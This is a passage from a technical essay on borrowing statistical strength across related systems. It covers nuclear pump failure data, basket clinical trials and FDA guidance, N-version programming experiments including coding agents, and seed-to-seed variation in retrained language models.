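The three best methods sometimes had about half the error of estimates from each plant's own records. The flexible method had the lowest error, followed by James–Stein (the shrinkage formula from Stein's paradox) and then the industry average. The differences among the three were small but statistically significant.

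The industry average did so well, even though it is complete pooling and a statistical test had firmly rejected equal rates, because the plants' own records were very short. A test can detect differences between rates that are still too small to make a short record the better guide. Gribok and colleagues give the pump totals in their conference slides: 55 failures in 9.3 million hours during the first period, or about 0.6 failures per plant. For a plant with an average number of hours and the average rate of 5.9 failures per million hours, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 7.9, larger than the rate itself. The industry average therefore has a smaller expected squared error than the plants' own records unless the standard deviation of the true rates is above about 7.9.

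The slides also list the pump records of five plants. The industry average for the first period was 5.9 failures per million hours.

| Plant | Own rate, 1998–2000 | Own rate, 2001–2015 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4 | 7.4 | Industry average |
| 2 | 0 | 7.6 | Industry average |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Own record |
| 94 | 29.6 | 4.4 | Industry average |
| 95 | 21.5 | 4.9 | Industry average |

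Plants 1, 94 and 95 looked several times worse than average in the first period but were close to average afterwards. An analyst who estimated their rates from the early records alone would have greatly overestimated them.

The uninformative priors probably did badly because they add failures that never happened. Jeffreys' rule, for example, adds half a failure to each plant's count. This has little effect on a long record, but over 99 plants it adds about 50 failures to the 55 that occurred, nearly doubling the industry's total.

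### The plants that pooling made worse

Even the best pooling method, the flexible one, gave a less accurate estimate than the plant's own record in 75 of 218 cases, about a third. The counts were 33 of 99 plants for motor-driven pumps, 13 of 34 for accumulators, 14 of 34 for air handling units, 12 of 29 for compressors and 3 of 22 for chillers.

Some of these losses may not matter much in practice. In one comparison in the slides, the plant's own record was better for 38 plants, only 13 of which had rates above zero. For the other 25, the plant's own record was apparently better because it gave an estimate of exactly zero, as it did for plant 3, and no sensible risk assessment would use that figure. The later records are also imperfect measures of the true rates. The pumps failed 168 times from 2001 to 2015, so if all 99 plants had the same rate and equal hours, about 18 would have had no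 failures by chance.

Plants that really do fail unusually often are a greater concern. Gribok and colleagues warn that shrinkage can particularly harm the estimates for these plants. Nobody can tell in advance which plants they are. An early record like plant 94's could come from a bad plant or from an average one with bad luck, and in all five records listed it was bad luck. Gribok and colleagues recommend pooling for accuracy across the whole industry, but advise an analyst who cares about one particular plant to consider all the available methods.

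A fall in the industry's pump failure rate, from 5.9 to 3.3 per million hours between the two periods, also complicated the test for every method. The early and late records were therefore not exchangeable, and pooling across plants does not correct for a change that affects all of them at once.

### Continuous and standby pumps

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh analyzed failures of ten pumps at one American plant, Farley 1. The failure rates ranged from 0.05 to 2.1 per 1,000 hours, a factor of about 40. They looked for an explanation and found that the four pumps with the most operating hours ran continuously, while the other six ran intermittently or stood by until needed.

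Applying their moment-matching formula to all ten pumps and then to each group shows how much the covariate explains. The rates are in failures per 1,000 hours.

| Group | Failures and hours | Average of the pumps' rates | Standard deviation of true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pumps | 75 in 350,032 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Four continuous pumps | 43 in 314,400 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Six standby pumps | 32 in 35,632 | 1.09 | 0.33 |

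Within each group, the pumps differ only about half as much as the ten pumps do together. Including duty as a covariate helps most for a new pump with no record. Its estimate is 0.21 if it is a continuous pump and 1.09 if it is a standby one, whereas without the covariate it would be 0.74 in either case.

However, duty separates the pumps imperfectly. One standby pump failed once in 15,720 hours, a rate of 0.06 per thousand hours, typical of the continuous pumps. Pooling all ten pumps raises its estimate to 0.14, and pooling only the standby pumps raises it to 0.46. If this pump is a standby pump in name only, using duty as a covariate makes its estimate worse. One continuous pump is also unusual. It failed 19 times in 31,440 hours, a rate of 0.60, more than five times that of any other continuous pump.

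Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh try to protect the estimates for such pumps by replacing the normal distribution of log rates with one that has longer tails, which keeps the estimate for an extreme unit closer to that unit's observed rate. They compared this version with one close to the normal distribution in two sets of simulations with 15 units each. Both versions cut the error for the middle unit, by about a third in one set and by more than half in the other. For the unit with the highest rate, the long-tailed version increased the error by 3% to 4%, compared with 9% to 11% for the near-normal version.

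They noticed the effect of duty only after seeing the failures, and they had only ten pumps, so it could have been a coincidence. Much larger records support the effect, however. In *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) estimate separate rates for about 1,300 standby pumps and 650 normally running pumps at American plants from 2006 to 2020. The standby pumps failed at an average rate of 91 per million hours in their first hour of running and 8.1 per million hours after that. The normally running pumps failed at an average rate of 2.3 per million hours. Much of the difference therefore arises in the first hour after a start, and standby pumps start far more often per hour of running.

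### Current American practice

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the figures from Ma and colleagues in its risk models for the country's commercial plants. For each kind of component and failure, the analysts first try empirical Bayes with plants as the units. If this fails or produces an implausibly wide distribution, they combine all the records and apply Jeffreys' rule to the industry total. The extra half failure then does little harm, because they add it once rather than once per plant.

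Empirical Bayes ignores the uncertainty in the fitted values of a and b, so the analysts apply a correction. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below* explains that the correction leaves each plant's estimate unchanged but widens the interval around it somewhat.

Old records become less relevant as the industry improves. Earlier editions used data from 1998 onward and kept adding years, whereas the 2021 report mostly uses the latest 15 years. Ma and colleagues chose this period to reflect recent performance while keeping enough data. This is a simple way to handle the kind of change that complicated the Idaho test, though plants could still improve or deteriorate within 15 years.

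A plant's own record can have only a limited influence under these arrangements. For normally running pumps, the fitted population has a = 1.97 and b = 872,000 hours. Each pump ran for about 5,800 hours a year on average, so a plant with six of them would take 25 years to accumulate b hours. With 15 years of data, its own record gets a weight of 38%. A plant whose pumps really are worse than average would therefore look better than it is for a long time, unless someone noticed the difference and attributed it to a cause.

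The commission's handbook on estimating such rates is still the basis for this work. Ma reports in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* that efforts to update it are under way. Idaho National Laboratory planned to revise the industry rates in about 2026, using data through 2025, according to its *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*.

*Appendix B Generic Failure Data* notes that Ma and colleagues also advise plants to check that their own data are consistent with the industry distribution before combining the two. For example, the worst of the 12 German plants had seven failures in 24,000 hours. If the population distribution is based on the other 11 plants, with a = 5 and b = 120,000 hours, the chance that a plant has seven or more failures in that time is about 6 in 10,000. The chance that the worst of 12 plants does so is still below 1%. This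 suggests that the plant does not belong to that population, so an engineer should find out what is different about it. An analyst who combined the data without checking would estimate 0.83 failures per 10,000 hours for this plant, although its observed rate was 2.9.

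## Trials and simulations in which the groups were not alike

Nobody knows the true failure rate of the worst German plant, so the error in a pooled estimate of it can't be measured. For hypothetical systems, analysts choose the true rate themselves and can calculate the error with the gamma-Poisson formula used in nuclear analysis. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in clinical trials, where borrowing data from patients who respond to a drug can make it look effective in patients who do not.

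### Errors in both directions

Suppose the records of safe related systems give a Gamma(4, 4000) prior, which has a mean failure rate of 0.1% and the same weight as 4 failures in 4,000 trials. The system of interest then fails 3 times in 300 trials. The posterior is Gamma(7, 4300), so the pooled estimate is 7/4,300, or 0.16%, about a sixth of the observed 1%. The 95% upper limit is 0.28%, which is less than a third of the true rate if that rate is 1%.

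Suppose the related systems failed often and give a Gamma(4, 400) prior, with a mean of 1%. The system of interest has no failures in 300 trials, so the posterior is Gamma(4, 700) and the estimate is 0.57%. A system with a true rate of 0.05% would get through 300 trials without a failure 86% of the time, and the estimate would then be about eleven times the true rate. The system would need 3,600 trials without a failure to bring the estimate down to 0.1%.

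An analyst is more likely to notice the mistake in the first case. Under the Gamma(4, 4000) prior, three or more failures in 300 trials have a probability of only 0.6%, so that result should make the analyst doubt that the systems are alike. Under the Gamma(4, 400) prior, 300 clean trials have a probability of 11%, which is not unusual. An equally surprising result would require about 1,050 clean trials. A short test can therefore reveal a dangerous system in a safe group, but it can rarely show that a system is much safer than the failure-prone systems it is grouped with.

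### Basket trials

A basket trial tests one drug in several diseases, or "baskets", usually cancers with the same molecular abnormality. *Frequentist Identification of Effective Baskets via the Generalized Information Criteria* justifies borrowing information across baskets on the grounds that the drug should work through the same mechanism in each and that some of the cancers are too rare for a trial of their own.

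*Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes*, by Thall, Wathen and colleagues, described an early design that treated a drug's effects on the subtypes of a disease as exchangeable before the trial. One application was a trial of imatinib for sarcoma. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, by Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013), compared separate trials for each group with a single trial that used a hierarchical model. Many later methods build on that model, according to *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024).

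A drug often works in only some of the baskets. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (Jin, Riviere and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the MyPathway study, which tested trastuzumab plus pertuzumab in several tumor types with an excess of the protein HER2. Response rates differed greatly between the types. In such a trial, the hierarchical model pulls the estimated response rates of the ineffective baskets too far towards the average. This raises the type I error rate, the probability of concluding that a useless treatment works. The corresponding error in a safety test is to conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

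A simplified trial with six baskets shows how large the effect can be. The drug's effect, in units of its standard error, is 2.8 in baskets where the drug works and zero in the others. Investigators declare the drug effective in a basket if the posterior probability of a positive effect there exceeds 97.5%. The hierarchical model treats the basket effects as draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation that the investigators fix in advance.

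| Assumed standard deviation between baskets | Weight on a basket's own result | Power when the drug works in all six | False-positive rate for one useless basket among five effective ones | Power for one effective basket among five useless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 100% | 80% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 89% | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 98% | 29% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 20% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 33% |

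Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Borrowing across baskets raises power when the drug works in every basket, but lowers it when the drug works in only one, because the five baskets where it fails pull that basket's estimate down.

Knowing the true spread of effects would not solve the problem. When the drug works in five of six baskets, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1.14, and investigators who used that figure would still have a 20% false-positive rate for the basket where the drug does not work. The model assumes that effects cluster around one average, but here they form two clusters, as the outcomes of retrained AI models sometimes do.

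Jin and colleagues used simulations to compare separate analysis with four methods of borrowing, including the standard hierarchical model. Methods that borrow tend to have more power but also produce more false positives. In their own method, the amount of borrowing between two cancer types depends on how similar their results are. It had about as much power as the better existing methods and could control false positives substantially better. This is encouraging, but Jin and colleagues also chose the scenarios in which they tested their method.

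### Too few groups to estimate the variance

A hierarchical model estimates the between-group variance and borrows less when it is large, which is supposed to protect against unlike groups. The statisticians Freidlin and Korn challenged this in 2013, and Jin and colleagues cite them for the finding that the standard model can greatly inflate the type I error rate in groups where the drug does not work. With ten or fewer groups, the results contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate.

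Moment matching, for example, pools the groups completely when their results vary no more than chance would produce, as it did for the six nuclear plants, one of which had a clean record. The following table shows how often complete pooling happens when the true effects come from a normal population with a standard deviation of 1 and each result has a standard error of 1, so that the true effects vary as much as the chance errors do.

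| Number of groups | Chance that the estimated between-group variance is zero |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 6 | 22% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 4% |

A full Bayesian analysis avoids estimating the standard deviation between groups as exactly zero, but with few groups the result depends heavily on the hyperprior, as it did for the nuclear plants. For example, in a simulation with six patient groups, *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019) used a very wide prior for the overall mean, with a standard deviation of 10, but a half-normal prior with parameter 0.125 for the standard deviation between groups. Even before any patient has enrolled, the second prior favors small differences between groups.

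The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar point in its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices. If a company combines a new study with only one previous study, the two may provide little information about the variance between studies, so the prior for that variance may have to be fairly precise. The company then has to justify the prior on grounds other than the two studies. Sometimes there are strong biological grounds for expecting a drug to work equally well in every group. Simple pooling may then be adequate, and a model that estimates the variance from six groups adds little.

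### Letting one group stand apart

In 2016 Neuenschwander and co-authors proposed a model, EXNEX, in which any basket may turn out not to belong with the others. The name stands for exchangeability and nonexchangeability. The analysis of a basket goes as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a prior probability that the basket is exchangeable with the others. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* uses one half.
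2. The basket's effect gets two priors. One is a population distribution that the other baskets help to estimate, and the other is a separate prior that ignores them.
3. The basket's own results raise the probability of whichever prior predicted them better.
4. The final estimate averages the two resulting posteriors, using the updated probabilities as weights.

Suppose that in the simplified trial, five baskets have an average result of 2.8 and the sixth has a result of zero. The standard deviation between exchangeable baskets is 0.5, and the separate prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 3. A result of zero is about five times as probable under the separate prior as under the population distribution, so the probability that the sixth basket is not exchangeable with the others rises from 50% to 84%. The probability that the drug works in that basket is 58%. It would have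 been 99.9% if the analyst had assumed that all six baskets were exchangeable.

With these settings, and with the other five results still averaging 2.8, the false-positive rate for a useless sixth basket is 5.9%. That is more than double the 2.5% of a separate analysis but far below the 99% under full borrowing. If the sixth basket is like the others, the analyst detects the effect 89% of the time, compared with 80% for a separate analysis and almost 100% for full borrowing. In this example, EXNEX therefore gives up about half of the possible gain in power but avoids most of the increase in false positives.

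The analyst must still choose the probability in step 1 of EXNEX. If all the baskets get the same probability, EXNEX also treats them symmetrically, which is wrong when the investigators already know which ones are likely to respond. *Borrowing Strength with Nonexchangeable Priors over Subpopulations* (2012) describes one such trial, in which the disease subtypes were not exchangeable beforehand. Its model treats the division of subtypes into clusters as random, which allows borrowing within clusters while accounting for uncertainty about their boundaries.

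An analyst must also decide in what respect the groups should be similar. In a randomized trial, this could be the treatment effect, which is the difference between treated and untreated patients, or the average response in each arm. *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials* compares the two in a case study of three subtrials with 20 patients each. For the second subtrial, the probability that the treatment effect exceeded 3 was 61.5% without borrowing. With the same patient data, it rose to 85.2% when the analysts borrowed according to similarity in the arms' average responses and fell to 40% when they borrowed according to similarity in treatment effects. AI testers face a comparable choice, since two models could have similar failure rates but respond differently to a new safeguard, or the reverse.

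### Mixture priors for past records

In 2014, Schmidli and co-authors applied a similar idea to past trials. They fit a hierarchical model to those trials and calculate the rate it predicts for a new one. This prediction, the meta-analytic prior, allows for differences between trials, so it is wider than a prior that pools all the patients as if they came from one trial. They then mix it with a vague prior in case the new trial is unlike all the old ones, and call the result robust.

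In the opening calculation, the Gamma(4, 4000) distribution can serve as the prediction from past systems, with 90% of the prior weight. The other 10% goes to a vague Gamma(0.5, 50) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and is equivalent to only 50 trials of data. The probability of exactly 3 failures in 300 trials is 0.51% under the first distribution and 7.4% under the second, so Bayes's rule raises the vague component's weight from 10% to 62%. The estimated failure rate is 1.00% under the vague component and 0.16% under the other. Their weighted average is 0.68%, about four times the fully pooled estimate.

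The same prior borrows heavily when the new record resembles the old ones and very little when it does not:

| Failures in 300 trials | Own rate | Full borrowing | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.14% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 0.16% | 0.68% |
| 4 | 1.33% | 0.19% | 1.19% |

Making the second component vaguer reduces the protection it gives here. Replacing Gamma(0.5, 50) with Gamma(0.05, 5), which has the same mean but counts for only 5 trials, lowers the estimate after 3 failures from 0.68% to 0.36%. The vaguer distribution gives 3 failures a probability of only 1.4%, so it gains less weight when they occur. An analyst who wants the vague component to act as a safeguard has to choose one that predicts a bad system's results reasonably well.

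The mixture also helps much less when the related systems are the ones that fail. After 300 trials with no failures, the estimate is 0.57% under Gamma(4, 400) alone and 0.45% under a mixture that gives it 90% of the weight. Zero failures is not surprising under Gamma(4, 400), so the result moves little weight to the vague component.

Nobody knows the right prior weight, but one can calculate how much weight the conclusion requires. Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, call this a tipping-point analysis. They use a mixture prior to borrow from the rest of a trial's patients when judging a subgroup, and find the smallest weight on those other patients that would establish that the drug works in the subgroup. If the release rule in the calculation with 3 failures required an estimated failure rate below 0.5%, the system would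 pass only with a prior weight of at least 96% on the safe related systems. Its developer would then have to explain why, before the test, they were that sure the system resembled the safe ones.

### Power priors and the cost of caution

A power prior discounts data from related systems by a fixed amount. The analyst raises the likelihood of those data to a power between 0 and 1, so each trial counts as a fraction of a trial. The opening example used a power prior with a power of one-third for models B and C. With a power of 0.1, the record behind the Gamma(4, 4000) prior counts as 0.4 failures in 400 trials, and the estimate after 3 failures in 300 trials is 3.4/700, or 0.49%.

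The next table compares the remedies. Its last column shows how much accuracy caution loses when the groups are alike. It gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) over repeated tests of 300 trials on a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Estimate after 3 failures, safe related systems | Estimate after no failures, failing related systems | Typical error if the system is like its safe related systems |
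|---|---|---|---|
| Full borrowing | 0.16% | 0.57% | 0.01 percentage points |
| Power prior, 0.5 | 0.22% | 0.40% | 0.02 |
| Mixture, 10% vague | 0.68% | 0.45% | 0.05 |
| Power prior, 0.1 | 0.49% | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| No borrowing | 1.00% | 0% | 0.18 |

Of the two more cautious remedies, the mixture is better when the main concern is a dangerous system among safe ones. Three failures change its estimate more than they change the estimate from the power prior of 0.1, and its typical error is lower when the systems are alike. Most of that error comes from tests in which a safe system fails two or more times by chance, which happens in about 4% of cases. The power prior of 0.1 does better for a system whose related systems fail, because it discounts their records even without evidence of a difference.

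The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) calls a discount static if it is fixed and dynamic if it depends on the data. Static methods are easier to design, but dynamic ones often have less bias and a lower average squared error when the prior and the data conflict. Dynamic methods also require more choices, such as how to measure similarity and how fast borrowing should decline. The draft does not recommend one method for all cases, but it advises companies to settle the details in advance.

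### How the FDA judges exchangeability

Under the FDA's 2010 device guidance, clinicians, engineers and statisticians judge exchangeability together. Clinicians should be unable to predict whether the new trial's result will be higher or lower than those of the earlier trials. If two earlier trials had adverse event rates of 5% and 7%, clinicians should have no information suggesting whether the new rate will fall below, between or above them. Engineers should be satisfied that differences in design or manufacturing will not significantly alter how the device performs on the outcome being studied. An AI developer could similarly ask its engineers whether differences in two models' fine-tuning would significantly alter how the models perform on the outcome being studied.

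If known differences make one result likely to be higher, the guidance allows adjusting for covariates, preferably with data on individual patients. Published averages may not be enough because they do not show how a covariate affected outcomes in the earlier studies. The analyst then has to assume that the effect was the same as in the new study.

The 2026 draft calls outcomes exchangeable if seeing their values without their labels would not help anyone guess which label belongs to which value. Its counterexample is a cancer drug that acts on a particular molecular target. Investigators expect the drug to work better in patients whose tumors have the target than in patients whose tumors lack it, so the two possible orderings of the effects are not equally likely. The draft recommends putting the known differences into the model, as Gelman suggested for schools.

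Both documents also recommend ways to keep the prior from determining the outcome. The 2010 guidance recommends that companies calculate the probability of their claim before the new trial, and that this probability be lower than the one required for success. The Gamma(4, 4000) prior would fail this check. It gives a probability of more than 99.99% that the system's rate is below 0.5%, so under a rule requiring 95% confidence in that claim, the system would pass before its first trial and would still pass after 3 failures in 300. The FDA describes the same danger in trials with children. If adult results are given full weight, they may meet the usual criteria for success by themselves, whatever the results in children. The 2026 draft suggests keeping the prior centered near the adult benefit but making it wider.

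Another check expresses borrowing as a number of patients. In the 2010 version, the analyst multiplies the new trial's size by the variance of the estimate without borrowing, divides by the variance with borrowing, and subtracts the new trial's size. If the number borrowed exceeds the number enrolled, the prior may be too informative. The formula gives about 30,500 borrowed trials for the system with 3 failures in 300 trials, if the analysis without borrowing uses Jeffreys' rule. That is about 100 times the size of the test and more than seven times the 4,000 trials behind the prior. The figure is large because the variance of an estimated failure rate shrinks along with the estimate, so a prior that wrongly makes a system look safe also makes the estimate look precise.

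The FDA has changed its position on false positives. In 2010 it asked for the type I error rate of every Bayesian design and was willing to accept a higher rate if the prior information was good. Its 2026 draft recommends against using the increase in that rate to measure how much a trial borrows. The draft argues that someone who believes the earlier evidence of a benefit should not judge the design by assuming there is no benefit. It also notes that dynamic methods borrow less when the observed effect is near zero.

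This argument is reasonable for a company that can defend its prior, but it assumes that the groups are alike, which may not be true. The simulations requested in the draft partly address this problem because they include the case of no effect in the target population. For real data, the 2010 guidance describes a test for a new study whose adverse event rate is unexpectedly high. The analyst measures the gap between that rate and the closest rate from an earlier study, then calculates the probability that the exchangeable model would produce a gap at least as large. A very small probability suggests that the new study does not belong with the others.

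The FDA is more cautious about basket trials in particular. In a revised draft of June 2026 on trials that test several drugs or diseases under one protocol, it says that analyzing each disease separately may be best in many basket trials because this minimizes bias. The FDA says a company that wants to borrow data across diseases should justify doing so by the similarity of the diseases and of the drug's action in them. The company should also report how often its method would give false positives and false negatives if the drug worked in only one of the diseases.

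## Experiments that build one system many times

Software developers can build the same system repeatedly from one specification or training recipe, whereas investigators cannot control the reasons that patients with different cancers differ. Systems built this way are close to literal draws from a population. Comparing them shows how much failure rates vary even when nobody knows of a relevant difference between the systems.

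### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. If two versions fail independently, and each fails once in 1,000 uses, they will fail together once in a million uses.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared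 the outputs with those of a trusted 28th program.

Six programs never failed. The median program failed 97 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, in about 1% of its runs. That program produced half of all failures and had only about a 14% chance of passing its 200 acceptance tests.

Knowing the programmers' university helped little in predicting which programs were bad. Virginia's programs averaged 433 failures each and Irvine's averaged 837, but Irvine's average drops to 318 without its worst program. An analyst who knew only where each program came from could reasonably have judged all 27 exchangeable.

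That judgment would have justified very little borrowing. The programs' failure rates average 0.07%, with a standard deviation of 0.19%. Under moment matching, the method applied earlier to the German nuclear plants, an analyst would learn about as much about a new program from a million tests on each of the other programs as from 200 tests of the new program itself. Leaving out the worst program raises the figure to about 1,200 tests, still tiny compared with the data behind it.

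The programs also failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too, although independence predicts less than one shared failure for that pair. Other pairs never failed together. For example, no Virginia program failed on any of the 260 tests that one Irvine program failed.

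Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at a chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people make the same mistakes without communicating.

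### Why independent programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put this idea into mathematical form. They treat each program as a random draw from the population of all programs that programmers might write. For an input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of that population that fails on x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

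P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, independently written programs are expected to fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs, which they call demands.

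| Demand | How often it occurs | Chance that a random program fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.0034% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. If the first program fails on a demand, the second has a 64% probability of failing on it too.

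De Finetti's theorem describes the same situation. The successes and failures of an infinite series of programs on a randomly chosen demand form an exchangeable sequence, and the distribution of θ over demands corresponds to μ. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, point out an exact duality between choosing inputs and choosing programs, since an analyst can fix a program and find the fraction of inputs on which it fails, or fix an input and find the fraction of programs that fail on it.

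The duality matters for pooling because the two fractions give different information about a related system. Suppose program B fails on a demand in the example, and the population of programs is fully known. The chance that program A fails on the same demand rises from 0.58% to 64%. The chance that A fails on a fresh demand stays at 0.58%, since B's failure adds no information about the population. B's failures can therefore be excellent evidence about which demands A will fail on, even when they are no evidence about how often A will fail. A's testers can use that evidence with little effort by running A on the inputs that made B fail.

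Littlewood and Miller extend the model to programs developed by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative if the demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose demands come in two equally common kinds. Programs made by method A fail on 2% of the first kind and none of the second, and programs made by method B do the reverse. Two programs from method A both fail on 0.02% of demands, which is twice the figure under independence, but a program from A and one from B never fail together.

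Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that these formulas describe averages over a population, while a regulator has to judge one particular system. Among Knight and Leveson's programs, for example, voting trios were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, yet some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

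### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, covering 23 models and three languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more.

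Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if programs failed independently. Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

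Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of programs and let each trio vote. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of trios had none. The number of trios that failed is exactly the number expected if 18 programs all failed on the same 419 tests and one other pair shared some failures. The population therefore has a large group of programs with no failures and another large group with the same mistake. The average of 387 failures describes neither group well, since the worst program accounts for more than half of the total.

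The label on a program mattered more here than in 1986. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. If all 48 programs were exchangeable, the probability that a given set of 11 had no failures would be only about 6 in 10,000. An analyst should therefore treat programs as exchangeable within an agent or model family at most. But Ron and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their results cannot separate the effect of a model from the luck of a single attempt.

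### Retraining with different seeds

Machine learning researchers can measure how much luck affects a model by keeping the training recipe fixed and changing only the random seed. In 2020, Tom McCoy and co-authors fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times from the same base weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, the models' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

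Alexander D'Amour and co-authors called the general problem underspecification. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in new conditions, so the test cannot show which of them the developer has. Researchers needed many complete runs to study this in pretraining, the stage that produces the base weights. The MultiBERTs project released 25 BERT models trained with different seeds.

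van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text. They trained 45 new models and added five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, with two exceptions among the 50 runs. Both exceptions were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training error. If size made no difference, the chance that both would fall in that group is about 4%, so the 40 smaller runs may have been a poor guide to the largest ones.

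Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. For these models, one run is a good guide to another run's failure rate, but a much weaker guide to which questions the other will get wrong. By contrast, some pairs of programs in the 1986 experiment had very different failure rates, but the worse program failed every test that the better one failed.

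The experiment also measured gender bias, which is closer to a safety property than accuracy is. The results varied considerably between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than to real differences in bias. An analyst who treated all of this variation as differences between systems would borrow too little information from the other systems when estimating each one. With repeated measurements of each run, the analyst could estimate the variance due to measurement error and subtract it.

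Developers also know more about a finished run than its seed. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to summaries of the weights over the course of training, and the two bad runs followed unusual paths long before their test scores fell. They could identify the bad runs from these paths, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. Ten runs are therefore exchangeable before training begins, but someone who has seen the training logs may no longer be able to treat them that way.

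The largest models in the suite are very small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its developers did not release the checkpoints. Training a leading commercial model even ten times would cost far more than most developers would spend to study variance.

### Results that form two clusters

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of this cost by training very small models with hundreds of random seeds. One experiment trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned a general method and one of models that mostly failed. The probability of success rose gradually with model size.

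If a developer trains only one model of each size, performance can appear to jump because the smaller model happened to fall in the failing cluster and the larger one in the successful cluster. Zhao and colleagues found seeds that produced such jumps and others that produced smooth improvement, with the same data and settings. A sudden change in failure rate between two successive models may likewise be due to chance in the two training runs, even if the developer changed the recipe only slightly.

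They also tested larger models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. For the smaller model, the results depended strongly on how much of the mixture consisted of test questions:

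| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near zero for most |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | About 25% or above for all |

Guessing would score 25%. The models near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so their low scores give little information about what else they had learned. With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model formed only one cluster. Two clusters therefore appear when a model is on the border of learning something, and a developer may not know when that is the case.

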